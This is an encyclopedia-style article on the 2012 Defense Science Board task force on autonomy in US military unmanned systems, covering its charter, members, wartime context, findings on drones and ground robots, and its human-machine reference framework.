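# The 2012 Defense Science Board Task Force on Autonomy: Origins, Charter and Members

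## The Defense Science Board and its earlier work on unmanned systems

The Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems was a temporary Defense Science Board panel that studied how far the US Department of Defense (DoD) could let drones, ground robots and other unmanned systems act without step-by-step human direction. The Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics requested the study in March 2010. The panel responded in July 2012 with a 125-page unclassified report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. Its central finding was that the armed services made too little use of autonomy that already worked.

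### A board of outside advisers

The panel's parent body, the Defense Science Board (the Board), dates from 1956. The Hoover Commission, which reviewed how the federal government worked, had urged the Pentagon to appoint a standing committee of leading scientists to look regularly for "radically new weapons systems" in the latest research. By the Board's own account, it began with twenty-five members, including seven at large. The others held their seats because they chaired the Pentagon's technical panels or the services' advisory committees, or ran scientific bodies such as the National Science Foundation.

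According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) news item *Defense Science Board to Review Basic Research* (2010), by September 2010 the Board had 32 members and seven more who sat ex officio (because of another post they held), on terms of one to four years. The Board's new study of the Pentagon's basic research was its fifth new task force that year, and others were working on subjects as different as nuclear treaty monitoring and climate change. Because its members could hardly cover all these subjects alone, the Board forms a task force for each set of questions, combining some of its own members with outside experts.

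In January 2026 the Secretary of War (the Pentagon's current title for its head) approved a Science, Technology, and Innovation Board to take over the missions of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee-Science, Technical, and Innovation Board* (2026) announced that the department would then terminate both older boards.

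### From charter to report

A study starts when a senior official signs a memorandum called the terms of reference (the charter), which sets the questions and names the leaders. The Pentagon appoints the other members, who hear briefings from the services, laboratories and industry. At the end, the members usually deliver formal briefings and a written report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out.

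A task force's report goes first to the full Board, which debates it before the sponsor receives it. Under the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026), a task force may advise only its parent board and may not independently give Pentagon officials even an update. The co-chairs of the autonomy study signed their letter on 11 June 2012, and the Board's chairman forwarded the report to the under secretary on 19 July. It apparently became public around the end of August, since Rees (2012) wrote on 6 September, in *Defense Science Boards Urges Greater Autonomy for Military Unmanned Systems*, that it had come out the week before.

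This procedure follows the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which regulates groups of outsiders who advise the executive branch. An agency must file a charter for each committee and renew it every two years. It must also announce meetings in the Federal Register and keep records that the public can inspect. A federal officer must attend each meeting. The Department of Defense's *Federal Advisory Committee; Defense Science Board; Charter Renewal* (2010) announced one such renewal on 30 April, the month after the under secretary ordered the autonomy study. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Charter* describes the Board's legal status as "discretionary", meaning that the Secretary of Defense had created it by choice.

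Meetings are open by default under the Act, but the Board routinely used an exception for classified information, which comes from a second statute, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. Before the quarterly meeting of May 2010, where members were to discuss interim findings from their task forces, the acquisition under secretary determined in writing that every session would be closed, according to the Department of Defense's *Federal Advisory Committee; Defense Science Board; Closed Meeting* (2010). The public could still submit written statements, preferably ten days ahead. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) gives a fuller reason for closing a meeting of the successor board, which is that classified and unclassified material are too intertwined to discuss separately without making the discussions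 useless.

That is a fair reason, but closing the meetings also keeps outsiders from seeing how the members reached their conclusions. Outsiders can read the conclusions and, in the autonomy report, a list of the briefings. One official could order a study, close the Board's meetings about it and receive the result.

The Pentagon does not have to follow the Board's recommendations. The autonomy report has a disclaimer inside its cover that its opinions and recommendations "do not necessarily represent the official position" of the department, and the chairman could only urge the under secretary to adopt them in his forwarding letter. Under the charter of the Board's successor, officials likewise "may act" on the advice.

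### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Three terms that people often confuse appear throughout the Board's writing on unmanned systems: remote control, automation and autonomy. Remote control means that a person directs the machine's every movement from a distance, as when a pilot on the ground lands a drone by hand using live video. Automation means that the machine carries out a fixed routine, such as flying back to base if the radio link fails. Autonomy usually means that the machine also chooses among courses of action, for example by working out a new route when a storm or an enemy radar blocks the planned one.

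The task force defined autonomy more broadly, as a capability, or a set of them, that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. Because this definition includes plain automation, the task force could list automatic take-off and landing, flight between set waypoints and automatic return to base among proven autonomous capabilities that the services neglected. The definition applies to single actions, not to a vehicle as a whole. The members added that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that its software contains the limits its designers set. They wanted to dispel the image, which they attributed to the press and some military leaders, of computers taking uncontrolled action.

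The focus on single actions also explains why they object to levels of autonomy, which are scales that rank systems from full human control to full machine control. They go back to a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest step, the person makes every decision. In the middle, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. A little higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the top step, it decides and acts alone and does not have to inform anyone.

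A scale of autonomy levels is useful for describing a single decision, but it works poorly when planners apply it to a whole aircraft for a whole mission. A drone can follow its waypoints unaided while one person steers the camera and another decides how to act on the pictures, so it operates at several levels at once. The task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and concluded that they drew attention to the computer at the expense of how the computer and operator work together. It proposed instead a reference framework in which designers state whether a person or the computer does each mental task, at which level of command and in which phase of the mission, and what they give up by that division.

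### The drone study of 2002 to 2004

Autonomy was a new title for the Board, but it had studied unmanned aircraft before. In September 2002 the Pentagon announced the first closed sessions of a task force on unmanned aerial vehicles, including armed ones, in the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board* (2002). The task force's sponsors asked what was holding back the "full and rapid" use of these aircraft and listed eight concerns, including cost, accidents, radio bandwidth and access to civilian airspace. The task force met seven times in eight months and reported its findings in the Defense Science Board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2004).

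The members thought the technology had proved itself in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, but they criticised how slowly the department was fielding it. In early summer 2003 the whole department had only 175 operational drones at least as large as the Pioneer, a small reconnaissance aircraft from the 1980s. They blamed military culture, competition with older weapons for money, a habit of cancelling programs just before production, and the reluctance of each service to use another's aircraft. Their most important recommendation was to get existing models into units faster.

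The next concerns were accidents and cost. Per 100,000 flight hours, the Predator (the Air Force's best-known drone) had 32 serious mishaps, the Army's Hunter 55 and the Pioneer 334, against 3 for the F-16 fighter. The comparison favors the F-16 because it had decades of repairs and redesign behind it, while none of the drones had flown anywhere near 100,000 hours. The task force's own graph showed the Predator's mishap rate falling much as the F-16's had when it was new. Failures of engines and flight controls made up 62 percent of drone mishaps. Human error accounted for 17 percent, and many of those accidents happened on take-off or landing. Crews still flew both by hand on some models, while others, such as the large Global Hawk, already did both automatically. The task force recommended automatic take-off and landing for every drone heavier than 100 pounds.

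Eight years later, the Defense Science Board again listed automated take-off and landing among the proven functions that the services underused. Some aircraft had it and some did not, and the 2012 task force called the use of autonomy "inconsistent across platforms". This illustrates how little effect the Board's non-binding advice could have, even though its chairman had endorsed every recommendation of the earlier study.

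Autonomy took up little of the 2004 report. In one closing paragraph on mission management, the members asked for research to raise "the level of autonomy", so that a single operator could control several vehicles, with more decision-making software on board and at the control station. The 2012 task force would later tell the Pentagon to drop that phrase. The 2004 members also judged that the Pentagon was, with a few exceptions, spending enough on drone technology. The 2012 task force disagreed, at least about autonomy, and found that Pentagon research was not pursuing the fundamental capabilities hard enough.

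The earlier study's membership list gives an idea of what "independent" advice means in such a specialised field. Two of the ten ordinary members worked for AeroVironment, the maker of the Raven and Dragon Eye drones, and the task force advised the Army to issue both more widely. Its executive secretary, a Pentagon official, directed the department's drone planning office, for which the task force recommended a budget of $10 million a year. These ties do not make the advice wrong, and people without them would have known much less, but they do mean that the people readiest to criticise slow procurement were often those who built or managed the aircraft. Another of the ten members, James Shields of Draper Laboratory, went on to co-chair the autonomy study.

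By then, the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board had also published a survey of the field, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (July 2003).

### The roadmap of 2009 and "Technology Horizons"

Pentagon planners, meanwhile, had broadened their focus from aircraft to unmanned systems of every kind. Their main document before the autonomy study was the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, dated 20 April 2009, which looked ahead to 2034. An earlier edition had been little more than an inventory. In November 2007, General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that it lacked clear goals for making systems work together and a long-term approach to new technology. The 2009 edition addressed these complaints by covering air, ground and sea vehicles together, including systems that did not exist yet, and setting goals for their technical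 qualities. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who approve what the services say they need, endorsed it.

The planners deliberately left detailed concepts for using the vehicles in operations, and the vehicles' operational requirements, out of the Pentagon's 25-year plan. The autonomy task force found problems with both in 2012. It found that commanders had rushed systems to war without time to work out how to use them, and it asked the Joint Staff and the services to improve the requirements process.

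In May 2010 the Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, completed "Technology Horizons", a survey of the research the service should pursue over the following two decades. Dahm ranked much wider use of autonomous systems first, largely because they promised to save manpower. He expected trust to be the hard part, because engineers had no good way to certify software that adapts to its surroundings and so can behave in more ways than anyone could test. The autonomy task force later made lack of trust one of its main themes, but the Air Force study cannot have prompted the task force, because the under secretary had signed its charter in March, two months before "Technology Horizons" appeared.

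## Unmanned systems in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2001 to 2011

When the under secretary signed the charter in March 2010, US forces had been using unmanned systems in Afghanistan for more than eight years and in Iraq for seven. Most of these systems had entered service because of the wars, often before anyone had settled how to use or maintain them. The task force thought the systems had proved their worth but needed far too many people to run them.

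### Counting the growth

The Defense Science Board reported that the number of deployed unmanned systems grew from 54 in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011. Both figures need careful interpretation.

The first figure is probably the Army's alone. Armed Forces Journal's *Robot revolution* (2010) gives the same number, 54, for the Army's operational unmanned aircraft in October 2001, and more than 4,000 for August 2010. If the task force compared an Army figure with a later one for the whole Pentagon, it overstated the growth, though the Army's fleet still grew more than seventyfold in nine years.

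The second number seems to count all the aircraft the services owned, wherever they were. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Roadmap*, a 2011 briefing, lists the inventory by type, and the types add up to 8,385. Far fewer were deployed to the wars. An Army statement in DefenceTalk's *US Army Roadmap for Unmanned Aircraft Systems 2010-2035* put the number of Army aircraft in theater at just over 1,000, about a quarter of what the Army owned.

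About 7,500 of the aircraft in the briefing were in the smallest class, those weighing 20 pounds or less. Of these, 6,225 were Ravens, which soldiers launch by hand. The services had only 199 Predators (counting the Army's version), 71 of the larger Reapers and 24 Global Hawks. The task force wrote mostly about the Predator, although the Raven was the most common drone in these wars.

The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on Addressing Challenges for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010) deals mainly with access to civilian airspace and with making the services' equipment work together. It has no aircraft numbers, flight hours, orbits or staffing figures, so it does not help to settle the count.

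Flight hours are a better measure of use, but some official totals leave out the small aircraft that made up most of the fleet. The *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* reported that coalition drones, excluding hand-launched ones, had flown almost 400,000 hours in the two wars by October 2006. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) put the wartime hours for 2009 alone at almost 500,000 and stated that unmanned systems reached one million combat hours in November 2010. One million is hard to believe as a total for all the services, because it would leave only about 100,000 hours for 2007, 2008 and most of 2010 together. It may be the total for a single service, since the Army statement in DefenceTalk claimed almost that many hours for Army aircraft alone.

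The Air Force preferred to count orbits, each of which means watching one area around the clock. The Defense Science Board reported 57 orbits and a goal of 65 by 2013, which it called an objective rather than a firm requirement. Planners had once expected to need 20, but demand had since reached 85. Flying 57 orbits continuously for a year takes 499,320 hours, and the task force separately reported that Air Force drones flew over 500,000 hours in 2010. The two totals are similar, although hours spent flying to and from the areas should have made the gap larger.

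The president's budget for fiscal 2011 had $6,055 million for unmanned aircraft, $525 million for ground vehicles and $47 million for vessels, according to the Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap, so aircraft received 91 percent of the total. The task force cited the same roadmap but gave ground vehicles only $227 million, because its table has a zero for research and development on them where the roadmap has $298 million. The roadmap is labeled "Corrected Copy", so the task force may have used an earlier version. The gap is larger over the five years from 2011 to 2015, for which the task force's table gives ground vehicles $1.2 billion and the roadmap gives them $5.0 billion.

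### What commanders wanted them for

The Defense Science Board named three missions that drove the demand: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR); defeating improvised explosive devices (IEDs, or homemade bombs); and pursuing "high value targets", the people commanders most wanted to find and kill.

The original purpose of unmanned aircraft was intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). A pilot in a cockpit can work for about 12 hours, but a drone's crew can change shifts while the aircraft stays in the air. Troops on the ground could also watch live video from aircraft overhead and see what lay beyond the next hill. The Department of Defense told Congress that by September 2010 the Army had fielded more than 1,750 terminals for receiving this video and the Air Force 4,928. The task force credited this direct link with saving lives.

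Drones could stay in the air for long periods, so their crews could trace IEDs back to the people behind them. If a crew watching a convoy route saw someone burying a bomb, they could have the convoy stopped and then follow the bomb-layers when they left. The bomb-layers might lead them to a house, and watching the house might lead them to a supplier or the bomb maker. The task force considered this more valuable than finding bombs one at a time, presumably because a bomb maker who remained free could replace any bombs that soldiers found.

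Most manned operations against high-value targets used one aircraft to watch and another to strike. The watching crew had to identify the target, pass on its position, wait for the strike aircraft and make sure that its pilot was looking at the same car or person. By then the target might have gone. Once the Air Force armed the Predator, the crew that had been watching for hours could confirm the target and fire without a handover. The charter expressed concern that concepts made for manned aircraft would limit the new systems, but forces in the field had already dropped one such concept, the use of separate aircraft to watch and strike.

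Drone crews often held their fire. The Defense Science Board found that they preferred to let other aircraft strike first and save their own missiles and bombs, because drones could stay over the area longer. Staff at the air operations center decided whether to strike, following the theater commander's priorities, and any aircraft that could arrive in time could then carry out the strike. The Predator's weapons therefore probably mattered most when no other aircraft was close enough.

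Most Air Force crews did this work from the United States, under an arrangement called remote split operations. A small team near a runway in the war zone launched the aircraft by direct radio link, handed control by satellite to a pilot and a sensor operator who might be 7,000 miles away, and took it back for the landing. Crews in the United States could also switch between theaters, for example when bad weather stopped flying over one country. Eight squadrons worked this way from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

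According to the task force, remote split operations needed only a third of the presence at forward bases that direct radio control would have required. They also made every orbit dependent on satellite bandwidth and could require a single crew to know three sets of rules of engagement. The Army mostly left control of its drones with units in the field.

### Robots on the roads

Ground robots mainly helped soldiers keep their distance from bombs. A soldier steered the robot by remote control to a suspected bomb, looked through its camera and used it to place an explosive charge, while the team stayed back near an armored vehicle. The Department of Defense reported in its 2011 roadmap that about 8,000 ground robots had been used in the two wars. By September 2010 they had gone on more than 125,000 missions, and bomb-disposal teams had used them to find and defeat more than 11,000 IEDs.

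The last figure is odd, because the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* reports that robots had already responded to more than 11,000 IED "situations" by October 2006. Both figures may be right, since a robot could respond to a situation without defeating a bomb, or someone may have carried an old number forward.

The Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap includes an operator's account of a Talon robot, which the operator called Gordon, that went through several attacks in Baghdad in 2007, any of which could have killed a soldier. A bomb went off about ten feet from the robot, and it kept working. A second bomb turned it upside down, and it took seven bullets in the firefight that followed. It returned to duty after three days in the repair shop, and soon afterwards a booby trap at a gate destroyed it.

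During a 2009 combat tour for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, one member of the task force studied route clearance, the job of finding and removing bombs along roads, in Regional Command East, the command for eastern Afghanistan. The Defense Science Board published some of the results. The soldiers interviewed thought the robots were important, but the junior sergeants' main complaint was that they could not modify them. Taking a robot apart put it out of service, and an experiment might break it permanently. The Army had not authorized any changes, so a soldier who had signed for a robot might have to pay for it. No service team in the area could make the changes for them.

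Insurgents often hid bombs in culverts, the drainage passages under roads, and they learned to obstruct the entrances. A photograph in the report shows a culvert with a cement block in front of it to keep robots out. A bomb-disposal technician in a protective suit is approaching to inspect it, which was the job the robot was meant to take over. The task force pointed out that the block cost almost nothing, while a robot that could get past it would need new technology.

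The evidence is thin because it comes from one member's interviews in one region and includes no count of how often a block stopped a robot. It is still a useful corrective in a study of autonomy, because better software would probably not have helped these soldiers much. They needed a robot they could adapt cheaply and permission to adapt it. The task force drew a similar conclusion and asked for robots that users or service teams near the front could modify.

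### Little autonomy, many people

These systems had little autonomy, even under the task force's broad definition, which includes plain automation. Troops flew small drones by direct remote control or through a handful of GPS waypoints, often with one person flying and another watching the raw video. Ground robots had even less autonomy, because a battlefield is harder to cross than the air. People decided whether armed systems would use force and which targets they would attack, and the Department of Defense expected this to continue "for the foreseeable future".

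All this remote control took a great many people. The Air Force declared that staffing its drones was its most critical personnel problem. According to the Defense Science Board, it was "not uncommon to have 170 people" supporting a single orbit. Each orbit also required 19 analysts to make sense of what the sensors collected, and the task force expected up to 2,000 once the Air Force brought in wide-area sensors such as Gorgon Stare, which film a whole district at once where an ordinary drone camera follows a street or a car. Multiplying each figure by the 57 orbits gives an idea of the scale:

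| Staff | Per orbit | Times 57 orbits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone supporting the orbit | 170 | 9,690 |
| Analysts, with existing sensors | 19 | 1,083 |
| Analysts, with wide-area sensors | 2,000 | 114,000 |

The table is only illustrative, since not every orbit needed 170 people and nobody proposed to put a wide-area sensor on all 57. The rows also overlap, because the 170 apparently include analysts. Elsewhere in the report, the task force wrote that about a third of the people supporting Air Force drones worked on analysis, which would be some 57 people out of 170, not 19. The two statements are consistent if 19 analysts were on duty in each of three daily shifts, but the members did not explain this. If so, the second row should be three times as large.

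The figure of 114,000 analysts is best read as an argument against hiring more of them. No service could find that many, so most of the pictures would go unseen unless software sorted them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, already had a backlog of over 25 million minutes of drone and other video, which would take more than 47 years to watch without a break.

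The Defense Science Board used the Predator as its main example of the waste. As the aircraft collected more data, the number of analysts who sorted it grew by 30 percent, but only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The task force also estimated that the Air Force could save 30 percent of the Predator's operating costs by automating takeoff and landing. It cited no source for these percentages, so they are more useful for showing where the members saw the problem than for measuring it.

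One remedy was to have each operator control several aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, had shown that one person could control four, but only while nothing went wrong. The members rejected the popular comparison with air traffic controllers, who handle many aircraft safely because each has a pilot to deal with an emergency. A drone operator is also the pilot, and when one of the four aircraft fails, must suddenly take over a machine he or she was hardly watching.

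### Rushed to war

Some of the extra staff were needed because the systems had been rushed into use. Many of the systems were prototypes that engineers had built to show that remote control worked, with little thought about which tasks a computer could take over. Troops then used them for jobs that the designers had never imagined. The Defense Science Board found that when the machines fell short, the military usually added people.

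Commanders got many of these systems through an emergency procedure for urgent wartime needs. The Department of Defense conceded in its 2011 roadmap that such systems had not gone through a rigorous review of requirements, and that officials had not fully considered whether the services could afford to keep them. As a result, spare parts were often missing because nobody knew how fast components would wear out. The services had no settled plans for maintenance or crews, and not enough bandwidth to carry all the video. Plans for how units would use the systems were so immature that troops could not use everything they received.

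Training suffered most visibly. Drone crews trained less to keep up the number of orbits, and Predator crews had no full simulator. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member and the Army took three, and the task force wanted the services to reconcile the difference. Many operators of ground robots first learned to use them on real missions. The task force members seem to have been ambivalent about this. In their summary, they listed learning in combat among the problems caused by haste, but in an appendix they presented it as proof of how quickly young soldiers master new technology.

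The Defense Science Board's boldest claim about haste is that no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing, in which military users try out a system in realistic conditions, before its release to the field. The claim covers an inventory of dozens of types, but the board cited no report from the Pentagon's test office to support it, on the Predator or any other system. The claim concerns only the order of events, so it would still be true if the Air Force sent the Predator to war and completed the tests later.

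The Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap lends the claim some indirect support. Its table of unmanned systems lists the acquisition status of most ground robots as "Other", while the Predator, the Raven and the Global Hawk are in regular stages such as production or sustainment. This is consistent with ground robots having been fielded outside the normal acquisition process, but it is not evidence about testing.

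Unmanned systems were tested largely through their use in the wars. The Defense Science Board reported that by 2012 most of them had accidents about as often as manned aircraft, a great improvement on the rates it had published in 2004, though it gave no new figures. Almost all the flying took place where no enemy could challenge American aircraft for control of the air, so some risks remained untested. The task force warned that physical attack, jamming and cyberattacks might cause far more trouble in a different war.

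## The charter: why the study was ordered and what it was asked

The under secretary for acquisition ordered the study in a two-page memorandum dated 29 March 2010, which the Defense Science Board reprinted at the back of its report. The memorandum contains a paragraph of reasons for the study, nine tasks and a one-sentence request for a roadmap.

The acquisition under secretary commissioned the study. The memorandum is on that office's letterhead and names it as the sponsor, and the Board sent the finished report back to the same office. Rebecca Grant incorrectly credited the deputy secretary of defense in the April 2014 *Air Force Magazine*, now *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

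### The stated reasons

The under secretary ordered the study mainly because technology was advancing quickly. This "dramatic progress" suggested that the services could build "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined" degrees of autonomy into their systems, though the under secretary did not name the technologies. The effect on the armed forces might be as large as that of "Net-Centricity", the Pentagon's term for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data networks so that one unit can act on what another sees.

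The second reason was timing, as the services were buying unmanned systems in large numbers. The under secretary worried that the services would limit these systems by applying habits from manned ones. The task force later gave the example of drones, which the services rotated back to bases in the United States. The aircraft could instead stay abroad until they needed major maintenance, and the services might then need fewer of them.

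It is reasonable to infer that wartime pressure helped prompt the study, because two of the tasks concern the number of people stationed near the fighting and the difficulties of introducing systems quickly. But the under secretary did not mention Iraq, Afghanistan, homemade bombs or the shortage of drone crews. The task force wrote at length about the wars to explain why the services had bought so many unmanned systems, not why the under secretary wanted a study.

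### Nine tasks and nine answers

The table paraphrases the tasks and compares them with what the task force delivered.

| What the under secretary asked for | What the task force returned | How complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge which autonomy technologies are ready | Reviews of six research fields, and a chart separating proven but neglected functions from those needing research | Full |
| 2. Review the services' plans and find missed opportunities | Surveys of air, ground, sea and space systems | Full |
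| 3. Assess the effects on training, staffing and forces abroad | Ways to save pilots, mechanics and analysts, without saying how many | Thin |
| 4. Find new uses for autonomy and their benefits | Many examples, such as swarms of cheap vehicles and satellites that diagnose their own faults, but no ranking | Partial |
| 5. Judge the value of autonomy to strong and weak enemies, and provide the basis for a net assessment (a comparison of the two sides) | Four scenarios for conflict with a strong rival and a discussion of weaker enemies | Partial, with no comparison of forces |
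| 6. Anticipate new weaknesses, and consider autonomy as insurance against network failure | Warnings about satellite links, jamming and hacking | Narrowed on cyber security |
| 7. Identify barriers, including doctrine, industry and purchasing | Poor design, mistrust, and purchasing built around hardware | Narrowed on purchasing |
| 8. Identify special needs in testing and simulation | An account of why existing tests fail, and a list of research topics | Full |
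| 9. Review the difficulties of rapid introduction, including safety rules and regulation of research | Lessons from the wars, with little on regulation | Full on the wars, thin on regulation |

The report's answer on testing is one of its most useful parts. Traditional tests, in which engineers repeat a scripted action and compare the result with a written specification, do not work for a machine that makes its own choices, because nobody can write the script. Safety staff on Pentagon test ranges also confined each unmanned vehicle to a planned path. If it left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the emergency system then wrecked the vehicle. They might therefore destroy a drone for finding its own way around a storm, even though it was designed to do so. The task force wanted models that predict what a machine will do and how certain the prediction is. Its example was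 Watson, the IBM computer that displayed its confidence in each answer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

The task force did less well on adversaries. The under secretary had asked it to review intelligence where possible, but the pages on China rely on air-show models, trade magazines and newspapers. The members conceded that any assessment of Chinese military drones was "bound to be speculative". The list of briefings includes no intelligence agency, although an Air Force general spoke about that service's intelligence work. The members may have read classified material that they could not print, but in the end they asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to write the threat assessments.

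They were more concrete about weaker enemies. A crowd of simple drones flying at random could disrupt American air operations, much as a flock of geese does at the end of a runway. An enemy could also ground American drones by outbidding the Pentagon for commercial satellite capacity.

In the sixth task, the under secretary asked what new weaknesses would come from relying on autonomous systems, and about insurance against network failure. Many of the external weaknesses in the report, however, belong to remotely controlled systems, such as operators being slow to change a plan and losing control if the satellite link fails. The members concluded that more autonomy on board would help, including when the network fails. Elsewhere they warned that autonomous systems can be brittle, working well in expected conditions but breaking down in others.

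The members also wrote that they "did not have the resources for a thorough examination" of cyber security. This is a serious gap, because autonomy consists mostly of software and the members warned that attackers might take over a vehicle.

The limit on the purchasing review hurt the study less. Four earlier Board task forces had studied Pentagon purchasing between 2009 and 2011, so this one considered only the problems unique to autonomy. It found that contractors owned the software on most unmanned systems, so the Pentagon had to go back to the same company for every improvement. It recommended that the government buy the autonomy software separately from the vehicle and own it, so that any company or laboratory could upgrade it.

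### The missing roadmap

The under secretary's last request was for a roadmap to realize the battlefield potential of autonomous systems "as rapidly and efficiently as possible". The task force did not deliver one, and the co-chairs did not acknowledge the omission in their letter or the executive summary. Murphy and Shields (2012) summarized the charter for a briefing that June, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. They listed all nine tasks in shorter wording but left out the roadmap and the request to review intelligence.

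The likely reason is in the report's technical chapter, where the task force called the services' efforts to write "vehicle autonomy roadmaps" counterproductive. Thomas Sheridan had meant the levels of autonomy to describe how a person and a computer share work at a given moment, but planners had treated them as milestones, as if each level were harder to reach than the last.

The task force thought this led to bad designs. A program that aims for the next level adds functions to the computer, because the levels measure what the computer does. Engineers then neglect the displays that would show operators what the machine is doing and why. When something unexpected happens, the operators cannot tell whether to trust the machine, and the unit has to add people to watch it. The task force also linked greater autonomy to friendly-fire deaths, citing research on the Patriot air-defense missile.

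The members also objected that ranking autonomy by levels encourages commanders to imagine a machine at the highest level that needs no people. They held that no machine, soldier or sailor is fully autonomous. However, the report's own section on testing still refers to levels, in a sentence that begins "As the level of autonomy increases".

### The reference framework

Designers who use the framework to divide work between people and the computer examine a system from three views.

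The cognitive echelon view covers the people involved, from the pilot and sensor operator up to the team leader and the mission commander. The mission timeline view covers the start, the main part and the end of a mission. The trade space view covers what the designers give up, under five headings:

- **Fitness:** the best possible performance in expected conditions, or the ability to cope with surprises.
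- **Plans:** following a plan efficiently, or checking thoroughly that it still makes sense.
- **Impact:** concentrating decisions and action in one unit, or distributing them.
- **Perspectives:** a close view of one place, or a wide view of the whole area.
- **Responsibility:** short-term goals, or long-term ones.

The small hand-launched drones, which often took two soldiers to operate, are an example of how this might work. The task force thought existing software could let one soldier mark an area and name a type of object to look for. The software would plan the flight and raise an alert when it found something. The first two views cover whose work the computer takes over and when. The risk, which falls under the fitness heading, is that the software recognizes only the objects someone has modeled. The designers would then have to decide who looks for everything else.

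The framework was unfinished. The task force called it a "candidate" and a starting point, and did not describe testing it on a new design. One list in the report swaps the descriptions of impact and perspectives, although the tables have them right.

The report also did not meet the under secretary's request. Its recommendations name the offices that should act but give no dates or costs, so a program manager could not have used them as a schedule. They come closest to a sequence in a short research plan, under which the Pentagon would first turn design principles into questions for designers, and then form teams from universities, laboratories and industry to experiment with likely missions. The case against levels is persuasive, but it rules out only roadmaps built on levels. The task force could have set dates for capabilities instead, such as automatic landing on every large drone by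 one year and a single operator for several aircraft by a later one. The under secretary had asked how to field autonomy quickly, and the report mostly explained how to design it well. That may have been the better advice after the haste of the wars.

### What became of the framework

The Pentagon soon had a roadmap anyway. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, presented the plans of the Autonomy Community of Interest, a group that coordinates autonomy research across the services. He began with the task force's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework. He then sorted the research, for which the 2015 budget had $149 million, into four areas:

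- machine perception and reasoning
- collaboration between people and machines
- teams of autonomous systems
- testing

These are almost the same four areas that the task force had wanted the Pentagon to emphasize in its research. That advice seems to have had more effect than the framework, which Bornstein cited but did not use to organize the work. His group might have chosen the same areas without the advice, however. He gave near-term and far-term aims for each technology without using levels of autonomy, so the task force could evidently have written a roadmap of this kind. Some of the old thinking remained. Bornstein states on an early slide that neither soldier nor machine is "truly autonomous", but one of his far-term aims is to gather test evidence on "a fully autonomous system".

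Robin Murphy, the roboticist who co-chaired the study, returned to the framework years later in a talk for the National Academies, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*. The talk applied it to the 2021 search of a collapsed apartment building in Surfside, Florida, where drone teams made about 600 flights. The teams flew for four purposes but used autonomous flight only to map the site. Even then, people had to process the pictures by hand, which was harder than the flying. The teams passed over an American drone with the most advanced obstacle avoidance and chose Chinese models that were reliable, easy to carry and recharge, and cheap enough to lose. In the framework's terms, the American designers had improved one capability but not the whole system.

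The case supports the argument that people do not always need a cleverer vehicle. It is weaker evidence for the framework, because Murphy used the framework to explain choices that the teams had already made without it. Murphy, one of the framework's creators, gave it modest praise about a decade later, calling it a "good start".

### More autonomy, and the use of force

The under secretary wrote as though more autonomy was desirable. The task force was to find "missed opportunities" and chances for "more aggressive application", and to remove obstacles. None of the nine tasks was to find out where the services should use less autonomy or when a person must stay in charge. None concerned the law or ethics of lethal force, although the Air Force already had armed drones.

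*Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists' notice of the report's release, joked that the Board was not calling for Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, "at this time".

In a passage on saving staff, the task force called it "essential" to keep a "human in the loop" for critical decisions such as releasing weapons. Some academic researchers were debating whether machines could reason morally. The members thought this debate increased distrust of unmanned systems and distracted people from the ethics of those who design, deploy and operate them. They complained that many companies and program managers seemed to treat autonomy as exempt from these ethical responsibilities. They cited a paper by Murphy and another member, David Woods, for this view.

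Other passages are harder to reconcile with keeping a person in the loop. The task force listed "overly restrictive rules of engagement" and legal issues over unmanned strikes among America's "self-imposed vulnerabilities", without saying which rules it meant. It also wrote that ground robots in combat would need to act within the rules of engagement, and that letting commanders delegate such decisions to the robots would be an important milestone. A robot that could judge whether the rules allowed it to fire would be doing part of the human's job. The members may still have wanted a person to approve every shot, but they did not explain how that would fit with delegating these decisions.

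In the task force's defense, the under secretary had not asked it for a policy on lethal force. The Pentagon issued one in November 2012, four months after the report. According to Grant, Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter's directive required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

### The questions the Pentagon asked again

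Two years later the Pentagon ordered another study of autonomy from the Board. Tucker (2014), in *The Military’s New Year’s Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*, quoted from that November's memorandum, in which Frank Kendall, by then the under secretary for acquisition, asked for ways to permit "greater operational use of autonomy". The request rested on the same assumption as the one in 2010, but Kendall asked about the social limits on autonomy as well as the technical ones, and he included the question "When is human intervention required?"

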